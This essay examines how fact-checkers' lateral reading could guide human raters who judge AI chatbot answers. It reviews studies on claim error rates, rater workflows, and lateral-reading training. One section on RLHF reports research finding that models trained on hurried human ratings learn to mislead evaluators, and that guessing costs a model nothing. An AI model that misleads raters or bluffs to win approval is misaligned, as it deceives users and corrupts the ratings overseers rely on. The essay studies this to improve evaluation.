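# Professional fact-checking and lateral reading as models for verifying AI answers

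## What has to be checked in an AI answer, and who already does such work

Fact-checking means comparing factual statements with evidence to decide whether they are true. News organisations employ people to do this, some before a text is published and others after a politician or a viral post has spread a claim. Companies that build AI chatbots pay thousands of people to do related work, judging the chatbots' answers on accuracy and other qualities. Fact-checkers' working habits might help with this, and researchers have studied one of them, lateral reading, in some detail. However, those habits developed around texts that people wrote and published, and AI answers differ from such texts.

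### What an answer contains

A chatbot usually answers a factual question with a few paragraphs that make several statements. A *claim* is one statement that a person can check on its own. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) collected 170 answers from eleven AI models to 85 questions about misleading information from Japanese social media. They split the answers into claims to see how many there were and how many were wrong. An answer contained 11.3 claims on average, with a range from 1 to 24. Only a quarter of the claims answered the question directly, and most of the others gave related information.

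Three professional annotators then compared each claim with web pages. Of the claims that the evidence could settle, 21% were false, and errors were about as common in the direct answers (70 of 320) as in the supplementary material (172 of 797). For another 29% of all claims, the annotators had pages to read but could not tell from them whether the claim was true. One chatbot, asked whether an ambulance is free in Japan, falsely replied that a call normally incurs a fee, then gave the correct number to dial. The error rate probably does not carry over to everyday questions, since these concerned subjects on which false information was already circulating. The mixing of true and false claims in one answer is a more general problem, because confirming one claim, such as the phone number, does not show whether another, such as the fee, is true.

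The wording of an AI answer gives little help in telling whether it is correct. Researchers use the term *hallucination* for output that sounds plausible but is factually incorrect (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, *Hallucination to Truth*, 2025). Such output often has the same tone and fluency as correct output, and people rely on those cues. The education researchers Wineburg and Ziv, in *What Makes Students (and the Rest of Us) Fall for AI Misinformation?*, cite earlier findings that young people judge online content by how it looks and sounds, and argue that AI text makes this a bigger problem. Participants in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) also had more confidence in longer explanations, although the extra words did not help them separate right answers from wrong ones.

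In one experiment, people were poor at judging AI answers to hard exam problems when they had only the text to go on. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed high-school graduates eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry that were too difficult for most of them to solve. Each problem came with an AI's answer, and half of the answers were deliberately wrong. Going by the reported percentages, people who saw only the answer accepted about 54% of the wrong ones. When an added explanation argued that the answer was correct, people accepted about 57% of the wrong answers, and acceptance of right answers rose from 61% to 75%. When people saw arguments both for and against the answer, they accepted about 47% of the wrong ones. These differences are weak evidence because each group had only 25 people, but accuracy did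 not get much above 60% in any group, and guessing would give 50%.

An AI answer also has no author to investigate. With a website, a reader can look up the publisher, the funder or the writer. Brandeis Library's *Generative AI and Critical Evaluation*, a guide for students, points out that a chatbot's text has none of these, so the question "who's behind this?" has to become "who can confirm this?". Knowing which company runs the chatbot tells the reader almost nothing about whether a particular claim, such as that an ambulance is free, is true. The guide dates from 2023, and its warnings about invented references reflect the chatbots of that year. Many chatbots now search the web and link to the pages they retrieve. Readers can investigate the author of a linked page, but the chatbot's own sentences still have no author.

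### Raters, and what developers do with their judgements

A *rater* is a person paid to judge AI answers, whose judgements developers use to train or evaluate a model. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes the job at OpenAI, based on leaked documents. The contractor reads a real user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques a set of answers. Anthropic told Cox that it also uses human review. Some OpenAI projects can include more than ten thousand contractors, according to a document quoted in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026). A second tier of contractors reviews the work of the first, and the instructions forbid these reviewers to use AI.

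Raters for Google's products gave Varsha Bansal of the Guardian a similar account, and casilli.fr reprinted her report in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025). One rater received a prompt with two answers, chose the one that better fitted the guidelines, and rated for "factuality" (whether it was true) and "groundedness" (whether it cited accurate sources). Another at first had 30 minutes per task, and later 15, to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words. If those words held eleven claims, the 15-minute limit left about 80 seconds for each, including reading time. Google had also told its contractors to stop skipping prompts outside their expertise and instead rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest.

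Rating an answer also costs far less than verifying it from scratch. Generalist raters started at $16 an hour, so a quarter of an hour cost $4 in wages. Niwa and colleagues spent about $7.50 per claim on verification from scratch, or roughly $85 for an answer of average length. Their work was research-grade, with three annotators on every claim, and no company could pay for that across millions of answers. Still, the gap is a reason to look at the whole *rater workflow*, meaning the instructions, form, time allowance, tools and review steps a rater works with. Even a skilled checker will not check much with only 80 seconds and no prompt to open a link.

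Rater accuracy matters because developers use the ratings to train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, people first score or compare a sample of answers. The developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements, because asking a person about every answer produced in training would cost too much. Finally, they adjust the chatbot so that its answers get high scores from the reward model. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three quantities: R*, what the developers really want, such as correctness; R^human, the rating a person gives under time pressure; and R^train, the reward model's prediction of that rating. Training raises R^train, but it raises R* only to the extent that the raters could tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

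If raters regularly approve answers that are confident, detailed and wrong, the reward model learns that confidence and detail earn approval, and training makes the chatbot more confident and detailed on questions that no rater saw. The scoring rule can do similar harm even when every judgement is accurate. *AI Is Trained to Avoid These 3 Words That Are Essential to Learning* (Wineburg and Ziv, 2025) reports OpenAI researchers' finding that "I don't know" gets the same training score as a false answer, so a model loses no points by guessing.

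Nobody has measured well how large the damage is in practice. Wen and colleagues trained a model in this way on questions about long stories, then gave evaluators three minutes to judge each answer. In one version of the experiment, the evaluators approved 41% of wrong answers before the training and 65% after it. A later re-examination, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in the set-up. The reward model never saw the story, and the chatbot saw so little of it that about 86 to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The critics repaired one version, using a newer model and giving both the chatbot and the reward model the full story, and there training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the part with human evaluators, and they accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to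 mislead. But their result undermines the idea that training on judgements must lead away from the truth, and much seems to depend on whether the judge can see the evidence.

Developers and outside evaluators also use ratings to rank models by how often people prefer their answers. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) note that the reason for a given preference is generally unknown, perhaps even to the person who expressed it. A rater who falls for a convincing error therefore moves the wrong model up the ranking, and nobody can tell why from the ranking. Google told the Guardian that its raters' judgements help measure how well its systems work and do not directly affect its models. On that account, the direct effect of a careless rating at Google is a distorted measurement.

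Links in an answer can sway such preferences even when nobody opens them. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports on more than 12,000 votes from the public website of the same name, where volunteers compare two anonymous answers from chatbots with web search. People favoured answers with more citations. For about 800 conversations, the researchers had an AI model check whether each cited page supported the claim beside it, contradicted it or was irrelevant. Irrelevant citations were associated with a preference for the answer almost as strongly as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285). These are correlations, and the voters were ordinary users, not raters.

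Researchers voting on a similar site for scientific questions behaved differently. *SciArena* (2025) reports that they clearly preferred relevant, correctly attributed citations. When Hou and colleagues reanalysed 12,249 of the site's comparisons between answers, they found that more citations slightly lowered an answer's chance of winning. These voters knew their fields and had access to the cited sources. We can't tell from this whether their expertise, their access to sources or the kind of question made the difference, but evidently people do not always prefer an answer just because it has links.

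### Two kinds of professional checker

In *pre-publication checking*, a checker verifies every factual statement in a text before it appears. Stanford Magazine's *You're the Fact Checker Now* (2017) said that established news outlets still employed editors and fact-checkers to screen information, while readers of other sources had to do the screening themselves. Like someone rating an AI answer, a newsroom checker has to go through the whole text, including the dull statements. But the newsroom checker can ask the writer where a figure came from. A rater has no writer to ask, and a chatbot's account of its own sources is AI text that also needs checking.

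The other professional model starts from a claim already in circulation. The checker investigates it and publishes an article with a verdict, called a *published fact-check*. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, does this for claims by politicians and public figures and for viral content online. Choosing what to check is a large part of the job, since nobody can check everything people say in public, and Full Fact also builds software that helps fact-checkers find the claims most worth their time. Much like a rater, the checker often has no help from whoever made the claim and has to build the case from outside evidence.

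### Lateral and vertical reading

Checkers of both kinds constantly meet sources they do not know. In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched fact-checkers, historians and students judge unfamiliar websites. The fact-checkers did better in less time, and the researchers attributed much of this to *lateral reading*, which means leaving a page soon after arriving to learn from other sites who is behind it and whether it can be trusted. *Vertical reading*, by contrast, means staying on the page and judging it by its own content, design and references.

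In an invented example, the website of a "Harrowgate Sleep Institute" carries an article about magnesium tablets and sleep. A vertical reader notes the article's sober tone and fourteen references, looks at the "About us" page and concludes that the institute is a research body. A lateral reader glances at the headline, opens a new tab and searches for the institute's name. The second result is a newspaper story reporting that a manufacturer of magnesium tablets set up the institute and funds it. The search takes a minute, and reading the article more closely would not have revealed the connection, because the manufacturer controls everything on the page.

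### Support, source quality and corroboration

Suppose a chatbot says that magnesium tablets help adults fall asleep 40 minutes sooner, and links to the institute's article. A checker can ask three questions about this claim, and the answers may differ.

A claim has *support* when the cited source says what the claim says. To test this, the checker opens the link and looks for the 40-minute figure. If the article gives 14 minutes, or describes only elderly patients, the claim lacks support, even if the article appeared in a leading medical journal.

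*Source quality* means whether the source can be trusted on the subject, which depends on who runs it, what they know and what they stand to gain. Lateral reading was developed to answer this question. The institute's article may contain the claim word for word and still be a poor reason to believe it.

*Corroboration* is confirmation of the claim by a second source that does not depend on the first. A clinical trial that the manufacturer had no part in would add a good deal of support, but a magazine piece that repeats the institute's press release adds none. Corroboration is usually the closest a checker comes to establishing that a claim is true, and it is possible even when the answer cites a useless link or no source at all.

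Existing schemes for judging AI answers do not always separate these checks. The "groundedness" rating in the Guardian's account covers both support and source quality, so a rater who finds the tablet-maker's figure accurately quoted has no obvious score to give. Miroyan and colleagues measured only support. Niwa and colleagues settled source quality in advance by accepting evidence only from 1,397 web domains, chosen because an outside institution had vetted them. Their annotators marked a claim "Supported" if a page from one of those domains backed it, whether or not the chatbot had cited anything, so the label describes the claim, not a citation.

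## How fact-checkers, historians and students judged unfamiliar websites

The idea of lateral reading comes from a study of 45 people. Earlier researchers had mostly watched ordinary web users, and Wineburg and McGrew wanted to know what skilled users do on an unfamiliar site. They recruited ten fact-checkers from well-regarded news and political fact-checking organisations, ten historians with doctorates teaching at universities and colleges in California or Washington state, and 25 first-year students at Stanford University. The working paper came out in 2017, and the journal version, McGrew and Wineburg's *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (2019), covers the same people and the same three tasks.

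The researchers expected all three groups to do well. Historians judge the reliability of documents for a living, and Stanford rejected 95% of its applicants in 2016. In a Stanford University news report on the study, *Stanford scholars observe 'experts' to see how they evaluate the credibility*, Wineburg called the group "the opposite of a random sample". The education technologist Stephen Downes thought it absurd to assume that historians and students would be experts at this. His objection is reasonable, particularly about 18-year-olds, but it affects how surprising the results are, not the differences the study measured.

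Each session lasted about 45 minutes. Participants used live websites on a laptop and said aloud what they were thinking, while the researchers recorded the screen and audio. At the start of every task, the researchers reminded participants that they could open new tabs or leave the site, so anyone who stayed on a page chose to. Each task had a time limit because people seldom spend more than a minute or two on a web page.

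Two coders then scored the conclusions with a rubric for each task. On about a quarter of the data, they agreed 92% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.90 (a measure of agreement that corrects for chance; 1 is perfect). This agreement is high, but one of the coders was McGrew, who had helped run the sessions and probably knew which group a participant came from. It also shows only that the two coders read the rubrics in the same way. Whether the rubrics rewarded the right things varies by task.

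### Two organisations of paediatricians

In one task, participants had up to ten minutes to look at two articles about school bullying and judge how far they could trust each site on the subject. One article came from the American Academy of Pediatrics, the world's largest professional organisation of paediatricians, with 64,000 members, a paid staff of 450 and a leading journal. The other came from the American College of Pediatricians, which broke away in 2002 because the Academy supported adoption by same-sex couples. The College had an estimated 200 to 500 members and one full-time employee, and it held that homosexuality was harmful to health.

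The College's article looked like a scientific paper, with an abstract, ten references and a doctor's name. In it, the College advised schools not to treat any group of pupils as particularly at risk of bullying, although several studies had found that gay, lesbian, bisexual and transgender pupils are bullied more than others.

Participants earned two points for a specific and correct description of a site, one for a vague description and none for a wrong one, such as treating the two organisations as equally trustworthy. On the College's site the fact-checkers averaged 2.0, the historians 0.7 and the students 0.16. Only one set of scores fits those averages and the reported standard deviations: all ten checkers got two points; three historians got two, one got one and six got none; and four students got one and 21 got none. Every checker judged the Academy's site the more reliable, while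 five historians wavered between the two and 15 of the 25 students chose the College's.

The checkers left the College's page after 32 seconds on average. The eight historians who left it took an average of 88 seconds, and the 16 students who did so took 100. "Checker C" spent eight seconds on the page before he typed the organisation's name into Google. He learned about the 2002 split from Wikipedia, whose entry linked to a Boston Globe story and to reports by two civil-rights groups. When he returned to the article, 80 seconds into the task, he stopped at a phrase in the abstract about not singling out any group. He took it as code for the pupils most likely to be bullied, and said he would never have known this from the article alone. Learning about the source changed his understanding of the text as well as his trust in it.

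Most of the historians read the article with some care, and seven of the ten commented on its references, generally as a reason to trust the site. One said that the sources were all academic journals, but four of the ten references were to an online dictionary, two Yahoo News blogs and the Alliance Defense Fund, a conservative Christian legal group. The other six did lead to refereed journals, but citing a journal doesn't show that the article represents the research fairly, and the same is true of links in AI answers. The geneticist Francis Collins had complained that, on another occasion, the College quoted one of his books out of context.

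Students more often mentioned how the page looked. They liked the headings and bullet points, the logo, the font and the absence of advertisements. One thought that a web address ending in ".org", which anyone can register, might mean a government subsidy.

The American College of Pediatricians replied in November 2017 with *Commentary on a Stanford University Study*. Its main author, Den Trumbull, had also written the bullying article. He called the fact-checkers "opinion checkers" because they had looked up what other people thought of the College instead of examining the article's statements or references. He thought the historians and students had done the real checking.

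Trumbull had an obvious interest in the matter. The task was also to judge how trustworthy the two sites were, and looking up the organisations is a sensible way to do that. But he was right that the task left out whether anti-bullying programmes work better when they name the groups most at risk. A checker could earn full marks without any view on that question. An organisation's record is evidence of how likely it is to give a fair account, but a disreputable organisation can still be right on a particular point.

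Trumbull also complained that the checkers had relied on the College's opponents, such as the Southern Poverty Law Center, which lists the College as a hate group. A reader who only adopts an opponent's verdict learns little. But the complaint is much weaker for facts such as why the College split from the Academy and how few members it has. Those facts were enough to tell the two organisations apart.

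### Who was behind a website on the minimum wage

For the next task, participants had five minutes to evaluate an article on minimumwage.com. The article argued that raising wages in the United States to Danish levels would lead to higher food prices and fewer jobs. The site looked like a research project, with links to the New York Times and the Columbia Journalism Review. Its "About" page named its parent as the Employment Policies Institute, which it described as a nonprofit organisation that sponsors nonpartisan research. Berman and Company, a Washington public relations firm, had created both the website and the Institute. The firm lobbies for restaurants and hotels, which employ many low-paid staff. Neither minimumwage.com nor the Institute's own site disclosed the connection to the firm.

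Readers could find the Institute by clicking on the website's "About" page, but they had to look at other sites to connect the Institute to the firm. Scores ran from 0, for someone who judged the site by its surface and never found the Institute, to 4, for someone who traced it to the firm. After the five minutes, the researchers told anyone who had not reached the Institute's site that somebody else was paying for minimumwage.com, and gave them up to three more minutes to find out who.

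Before this hint, the checkers averaged 3.3, the historians 1.3 and the students 0.52. The checkers found the Institute after 51 seconds on average, while the historians needed 3 minutes 40 seconds and the students 5 minutes 18 seconds. By the end, all ten checkers, six historians and ten students had traced the site to the public relations firm. At least two of those historians and five of those students needed the hint, because only four historians and five students had found the Institute unaided.

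"Checker A" spent six seconds on the article. She opened the "About" page, followed the link to the Institute and read the Institute's description of itself, which she called "profoundly not helpful". Then she searched for its name. She skipped the first four results and opened an entry on SourceWatch, a wiki about lobbying and public relations, where she read that the Institute was one of several front groups created by a PR firm. The entry quoted a New York Times reporter who had visited the address and seen no sign of an office for the Institute. To check the wiki's claim against its source, she followed the citation to a radio story, searched that page for the Institute's name and confirmed the point. All this took a little over two minutes.

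"Historian K" also tried to read laterally, about a minute into the task, but she didn't know how to search for what she wanted. She typed the site's name as separate words, without quotation marks or an added term such as "funding", and got a page of results from the organisation she was investigating. She added the word "conservative" with a question mark, but that didn't help. She then went back to minimumwage.com and tried to judge the quality of its research.

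Four-fifths of the students spent none of the first five minutes investigating who ran the site. Some left the article quickly, but only for other parts of minimumwage.com. One spent two minutes on an interactive map of wages and unemployment by state. The average time before people left a page is therefore a poor measure of skill on its own, since a restless reader may leave as fast as an expert.

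The score on this task depended entirely on finding the backer. A participant who compared the article's figures on Danish wages with official statistics and found them wrong would have earned no points for it, although that is good fact-checking. A participant could also score 4 without learning whether any statement in the article was false, and lobbyists sometimes publish accurate figures. The fact-checkers were clearly much better than the others at discovering who ran a website, but the task did not test who was better at checking the economics.

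### Who paid for a lawsuit

In the task closest to verifying a claim, participants first read a short printed news report on *Vergara v. California*. Lawyers had filed the suit in 2012 on behalf of nine California school pupils, arguing that the state's teacher tenure rules denied equal protection to pupils with ineffective teachers. The report did not mention who was paying for the case. The researchers then told participants that the legal bill exceeded a million dollars and gave them five minutes on the web to find out who had paid it. The answer was David Welch, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur who had founded the organisation Students Matter to bring the case.

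Here the students were fastest, averaging 1 minute 42 seconds, compared with 2 minutes 1 second for the historians and 2 minutes 8 seconds for the fact-checkers. These gaps are small relative to the variation within each group (standard deviations of 56 to 93 seconds), so the three groups probably worked at about the same speed.

The groups differed more in how well they supported the answer. Participants who never found Welch scored 0. Those who found his name in a single questionable source scored 1, and those who used several questionable sources scored 2. Using a source with well-established credentials, such as the Los Angeles Times, earned a 3, and adding a second source of any kind earned a 4. The checkers averaged 3.6, the historians 2.4 and the students 2.3. Of the differences between pairs of groups, Wineburg and McGrew report only the one between checkers and students as significant.

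Two people who gave the same correct answer show what the scores reflect. "Student 17" found Welch's name in 34 seconds on vergaratrial.com, a site a teachers' union had set up to oppose the lawsuit, and accepted it without commenting on who ran the site. "Checker D" took 50 seconds to find the name on Wikipedia and confirm it in the Washington Post. Her answer was better supported, and someone who believes whatever site he lands on will eventually be wrong, but here the extra care did not change the result. A score of 4 did not require independent sources, so a Wikipedia entry based on the newspaper story would have counted as a second source even though it would have added no corroboration.

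The fact-checkers' lead was also smaller than on the other tasks. They outscored the students by about a third of the scale, compared with roughly 70% on minimumwage.com and 92% on the College's site. They outscored the historians by 30% of the scale, compared with 50% and 65% on those two sites. The comparison is rough because the rubrics differ, but it suggests that much of the fact-checkers' advantage came from recognizing when sites concealed their interests, and that other capable people came closer to them when the task was to find and confirm a fact that many outlets had reported.

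One of the historians never found Welch. "Historian N" began at Wikipedia, which had the answer, but went straight to the references for a link to the case and spent nearly three minutes in the original court brief, which did not mention Welch. He then landed on the site of Students Matter, recognised the lead lawyer's name, and concluded that the pupils had a well-funded legal team.

### What the fact-checkers did differently

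Before reading an unfamiliar source closely, the fact-checkers found out what kind of source it was. The researchers call this *taking bearings*. In a 2016 article for Education Week, they had compared it to hikers lost in a forest consulting a compass, because looking at the ground won't tell them the way out. All the fact-checkers took bearings on the two paediatric organisations. Seven historians never did, and an eighth did so only after four minutes of reading. Only one student did anything comparable, also after nearly four minutes.

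Lateral reading is the usual way to take bearings on the web, but there are others. Checkers A and D began with the College's own "About Us" page. "Historian H", one of the two historians who worked like the checkers, opened the College's list of resources and noticed a link to Focus on the Family. He confirmed that this was the organisation founded by the evangelist James Dobson and guessed correctly that the College had an agenda on homosexuality. So readers can learn something useful without leaving a site, provided they are trying to identify its owner and don't treat the owner's description of itself as conclusive.

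The checkers were also slower to click, practising *click restraint*, which means scanning the whole page of search results before opening any. Students often opened one of the first results without giving a reason. Checker D spent nearly 20 seconds on her results for the Vergara case, reading the web addresses and the short extracts under each title. She skipped the first three results, which all belonged to Students Matter, then the union's site and one from an organisation she did not know. She opened three news stories and the Wikipedia entry. The order of search results is a poor guide to quality because website owners work to push their pages up the list. On a disputed subject, the parties to the dispute may well fill the top results, as they did here.

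Scanning a list of search results for twenty seconds is of little use to someone who does not recognise the names on it. The checkers knew a great deal about sources, including where publications sat on the political spectrum and that nonprofit status is weak evidence of an organisation's motives. Some of this knowledge may have been closer to the subject of the tasks, since all three concerned American political disputes and eight of the ten checkers worked in New York or Washington for organisations that cover such disputes. The New York Times had written about Berman and Company's methods in 2014.

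The checkers also used simple search techniques. They put names in quotation marks so that the search engine looked for the exact phrase, opened links in new tabs to keep the list of results in view, and used the browser's search function to jump to a name in a long page. These techniques matter when time is short, and Historian K's search failed for lack of them. The historians were older than the checkers, with an average age of 47 against 34, and were perhaps less used to working on a screen. But age cannot be the main explanation, because the students were 18 or 19, spent at least four hours a day online and did worst.

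Wineburg and McGrew also offer the demands of the job as an explanation. A fact-checker can lose her job over a mistake, and the head of checking at a national publication told them that "the greatest enemy of fact checking is hubris". Checker D said that the College's name sounded formal but that she always wanted to make sure. This explanation is plausible, and it would matter a good deal for raters, whose working conditions depend on the companies that hire them. But the evidence for it is thin, because the researchers did not vary the consequences of an error.

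A study of this kind also can't show how much each habit contributed, because the same ten people had all of them. The other participants' failures give some indication. Historian K wanted to find out who ran the site but didn't know how. Most of the students opened new tabs with ease and could tell the New York Times from the National Enquirer, a tabloid, but it didn't occur to them to ask who was behind a page. People seem to need both to ask who runs a site and to know how to find out.

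### Why most of the historians did badly

It is odd that historians in particular were taken in, because they are trained to ask who wrote a document and why. Earlier research found that they do this far more than mathematicians, who regard a paper's author as a distraction. Most of the historians did look for an author on the College's site, but they took the doctor's name and professional association they found there at face value.

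Wineburg and McGrew explain this with the *representativeness heuristic*, a term from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman for judging how likely something is to belong to a category by how much it resembles a typical member. The College's page resembled a page from a medical association, so people treated it as one. Resemblance is a bad guide when a site's owner has a reason to imitate the real thing and can do so easily. The fact-checkers did not use checklists for evaluating websites, which can make matters worse because many of them direct readers to the features that create this resemblance, such as a named author, a list of references and correct spelling.

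The researchers offer a different reason for the three minutes Historian N spent on the court brief, which is that historians learn to look for primary sources. Reading the brief would have been a good start for a history of the case, but it was a slow way to find out who had paid for it.

In a companion study, *Internet or Archive?*, McGrew (2021) asked fact-checkers, historians and college students to research online whether Margaret Sanger, the founder of Planned Parenthood, had supported euthanasia. On this question the historians worked much as the fact-checkers did. Both groups used the search results page to understand the political argument about Sanger and to choose reliable sites, and both looked for authoritative secondary sources. The students clicked near the top of the list and preferred primary sources. So historians can show click restraint, and they do not always go straight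 to the original document. Their trouble in the 2017 tasks may have come more from unfamiliarity with present-day lobby groups and their websites than from a general weakness in reading online.

McGrew may have observed the same people. The 2017 sessions included six tasks, and one that the working paper omits was a web search on a historical question with present-day consequences. Wineburg and McGrew say that results on the omitted tasks were broadly consistent with results on the three they describe. If the Sanger question was one of the omitted tasks, their claim holds for the students but hardly for the historians, and the three tasks in the paper make the historians look worse than all six would have.

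### How far the results can be generalised

With ten people in a group, each person counts for a tenth of the result. Historians H and S left minimumwage.com's article after 26 seconds on average, while their eight colleagues took more than two minutes. If the researchers had happened to recruit four such historians instead of two, the gap between the professions would have looked much narrower. They acknowledge this, and add that a sample of 45 is large for studies in which people think aloud. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference between checkers and historians on the College's site or on minimumwage.com (p = 0.003 for both). The results don't show whether fact-checkers at less prestigious organisations, or under tighter deadlines, would do as well. The researchers say librarians and experienced Wikipedia editors might do equally well, but they did not test any.

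In *Emerging and established readers’ cognitive and metacognitive strategies during online evaluation*, Corrigan and Forzani (2025) found that expert readers relied more on corroboration than novices did and monitored their own thinking more closely. This is consistent with Checker A following a wiki's citation to its source, although corroborating a claim and investigating a publisher are different skills.

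The conditions were also artificial. Participants did not choose the sites, they had to talk as they worked, and a researcher warned them when they had a minute left. The time limits probably favoured the fact-checkers, whose methods are quick. Wineburg and McGrew accept that everyone would have reached better conclusions with an hour for each task, but defend the limits because nobody spends an hour on such questions in ordinary life. The limits are fairly realistic for raters, since one of Google's contractors had 15 minutes for a whole answer.

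The choice of websites matters more. The College and minimumwage.com both looked more neutral than they were, and journalists and critics had already written about both, so a search for either name revealed this within a minute or two. The only trustworthy site in these two tasks belonged to the largest organisation in its field. The researchers did not report a task with an honest but obscure site, such as one run by a small research group that nobody has written about. A lateral reader would find almost nothing about such a site, and would have to decide whether this was a bad sign or go back and read the page.

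## Whether lateral reading can be taught to other people

The fact-checkers who saw through minimumwage.com learned their habits on the job. Companies that want raters to work the same way will have to teach them, probably in hours rather than years. Researchers have tested such teaching many times on school pupils, university students and members of the public, but none of the studies below involved paid raters, so any conclusion about raters is an inference.

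### The average effect and how much it varies

Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner (2025), in *Judging a text by its author*, combined 64 controlled studies, with 17,120 participants in total. Each study compared people given some training in judging sources with people given none. To put different tests on one scale, the researchers used Hedges' g, which is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores within a group), with a slight correction for small samples. The average g was 0.42. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained person did better than about 66% of untrained people, compared with 50% if training had no effect.

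Results varied widely around that average. The 95% prediction interval, which should contain the effect found by a similar new study 95% of the time, ran from −0.33 to 1.17. A negative value means the trained people did worse. If the effects follow a bell curve, roughly one new course in seven would have no effect or do harm. So a company that buys a course for its raters can't assume the course will work.

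Lateral reading had the highest average effect of the four approaches the researchers compared (g = 0.55, from 14 studies), meaning that the average trained person did better than about 71% of untrained people. Its prediction interval was just as wide (−0.34 to 1.44). The older approaches teach people to examine a document's author, date and purpose, or to compare several documents. Lateral reading's lead over them was uncertain (p = 0.093) and counts as significant only because the researchers set their threshold at 10% instead of the usual 5%. Lateral reading probably works at least as well as the alternatives, but the evidence that it works better is weak.

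The real effects may also be smaller than these averages, because studies that find no effect are less likely to be published. Fendt and colleagues consider such bias unlikely, and one of their corrections for it lowered the overall average only to 0.36. But another of their tests suggests more bias, since about 51% of the effects were statistically significant, compared with an estimated 16% if every result were available.

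Training had a larger effect on how people searched (g = 0.51) and what they knew about sources (0.52) than on whether they judged credibility correctly (0.29). The last figure is the most relevant to raters, whose job is to give correct judgements. The meta-analysis also excluded studies that dealt only with checking claims, which is a large part of a rater's work.

Such training could make people suspicious of everything, which wouldn't help them tell true claims from false ones. In an experiment with 1,336 people (*Differential Effects of Digital Media Literacy Interventions*), training on cues within the content, such as odd formatting, had this effect. People who learned to consult outside sources became more trusting of true news and less trusting of false news.

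### What students did after a course

For *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (2021), Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues trained high-school teachers in an American city to give six one-hour lessons over three months in a compulsory government course. Students who had the lessons improved significantly more than students in ordinary classes at judging the credibility of online material. The teachers were regular staff, which suggests that the method can be taught without its inventors present.

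Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Improving college students’ fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction*, show in more detail who learns lateral reading and who doesn't. They studied 230 first-year students at a public university with open admissions. Four instructors each taught two versions of a civics course. In one, 136 students had three class sessions on lateral reading, three more to practise on material about immigration, and three homework assignments. The other 94 took the usual course.

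Before and after the class sessions, the students judged four items from the web and explained their judgements in writing. One item was a photograph of deformed flowers, supposedly taken near the Fukushima nuclear plant. Students earned 4 points if they searched elsewhere and judged the item correctly, 3 if they searched but judged it incorrectly, and at most 2 if they did not search. Both groups began with an average of 1.2. About two weeks after the last session, the trained students averaged 2.2 and the others had not improved.

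That is a large difference, but the trained students still earned full marks on only about one item in four, and 39% of them never earned full marks on any. They did best on news stories, where 44% earned full marks. They did worst, at 14%, on messages from organisations with an interest in the subject, such as a mining association's video about coal technology. The scoring on these items accepted any rating from low to high trust, so students probably lost marks mainly because they did not look up the organisation, which is the main purpose of lateral reading.

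Each additional homework assignment a student attempted was associated with about 1.8 times the odds of full marks on an item, although diligent students may simply have learned more in class as well. Results also varied by instructor, and one instructor's students had about four times the odds of full marks that another's had.

Brodsky and colleagues also asked students how often they checked information with other sources or looked up the author and publisher. Before the course, the average answer was between "sometimes" and "often", but only 7% of students had searched and reached the right conclusion on at least one of the four items. Students who earned a 4 at least once after the course had reported no more checking beforehand than students who never earned one. A company will therefore learn little by asking its raters whether they verify claims.

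### Tests that cannot show whether people searched

Much misinformation research has an even more basic measurement problem. *Measuring what matters* points out that many tests show people a headline or a screenshot and ask them to rate it. People can't leave a screenshot, so they can only read it vertically. One test expected people to reject an invented tweet about left-wing extremism damaging the world economy. But Foreign Policy had published a similar headline about far-right extremism, and a quick search would have shown that the magazine was a respectable source.

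The researchers tried a different kind of test with a biology teacher's ninth-grade students, who had five one-hour lessons over a school year. The students had to decide, with a live internet connection, whether a website was a reliable source on climate change. On one version of the test, the site belonged to Friends of Science, a group with fossil-fuel funding that denies that people are responsible for global warming. Before the lessons, 7% of the 109 written answers showed an attempt to investigate who was behind the site, and afterwards 61% did. The researchers didn't use a control group because they wanted to find out what the test revealed about students' reasoning, so the lessons may not explain all of the increase.

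Some of the students who left the site still reached the wrong conclusion. They found that engineers worked for the organisation, or that it received money from large companies such as Exxon Mobil, and took this as a sign of credibility. Others cited Wikipedia but missed the information that mattered. These students had learned to open a new tab but not how to weigh what they found, which may help explain why training affects searching more than judgement. A fact-checker knows why an oil company's money matters on this subject, and a few hours of lessons on searching may not teach this.

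### How long the effects last

Few studies test people again after a delay. The largest recent trial to do so, *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* (2026), involved a nationally representative sample of 2,666 German adults. One group learned lateral reading to tell trustworthy news outlets from untrustworthy ones, and another learned to search for evidence on specific claims. Both groups became slightly better at telling good information from bad, though not all the gains were clearly different from zero. Both also appeared to search more.

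Two weeks later, there was no detectable difference between the trained groups and the control group. All the groups, including the control group, had improved in the meantime, so forgetting probably doesn't explain the result. Taking the test once may have served as practice.

A Swedish study found no lasting effect either. Nygren and Efimova (2025), in *Investigating the long-term impact of misinformation interventions in upper secondary education*, tested 182 students who had a roughly half-hour workshop on checking news that ended with a class discussion. Three months later, the students rated news posts no better than a control group of 79, apart from a marginal gain on one of the two posts (p = 0.056). The share who said they had used a tool such as Google or a reverse image search went from 12% before the workshop to 13% after it, compared with 14% to 15% in the control group.

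This is limited evidence of forgetting because Nygren and Efimova did not test the students straight after the workshop. The effect may have faded, or it may never have appeared at that school. They also could not fully control how the school assigned classes to groups, and the sample was too small to rule out modest effects. Earlier research on the same workshop found a sizeable gain within days (d = 0.65, on a scale similar to that of g). Still, neither this study nor the German trial gives any reason to expect that one short session will change how people work months later.

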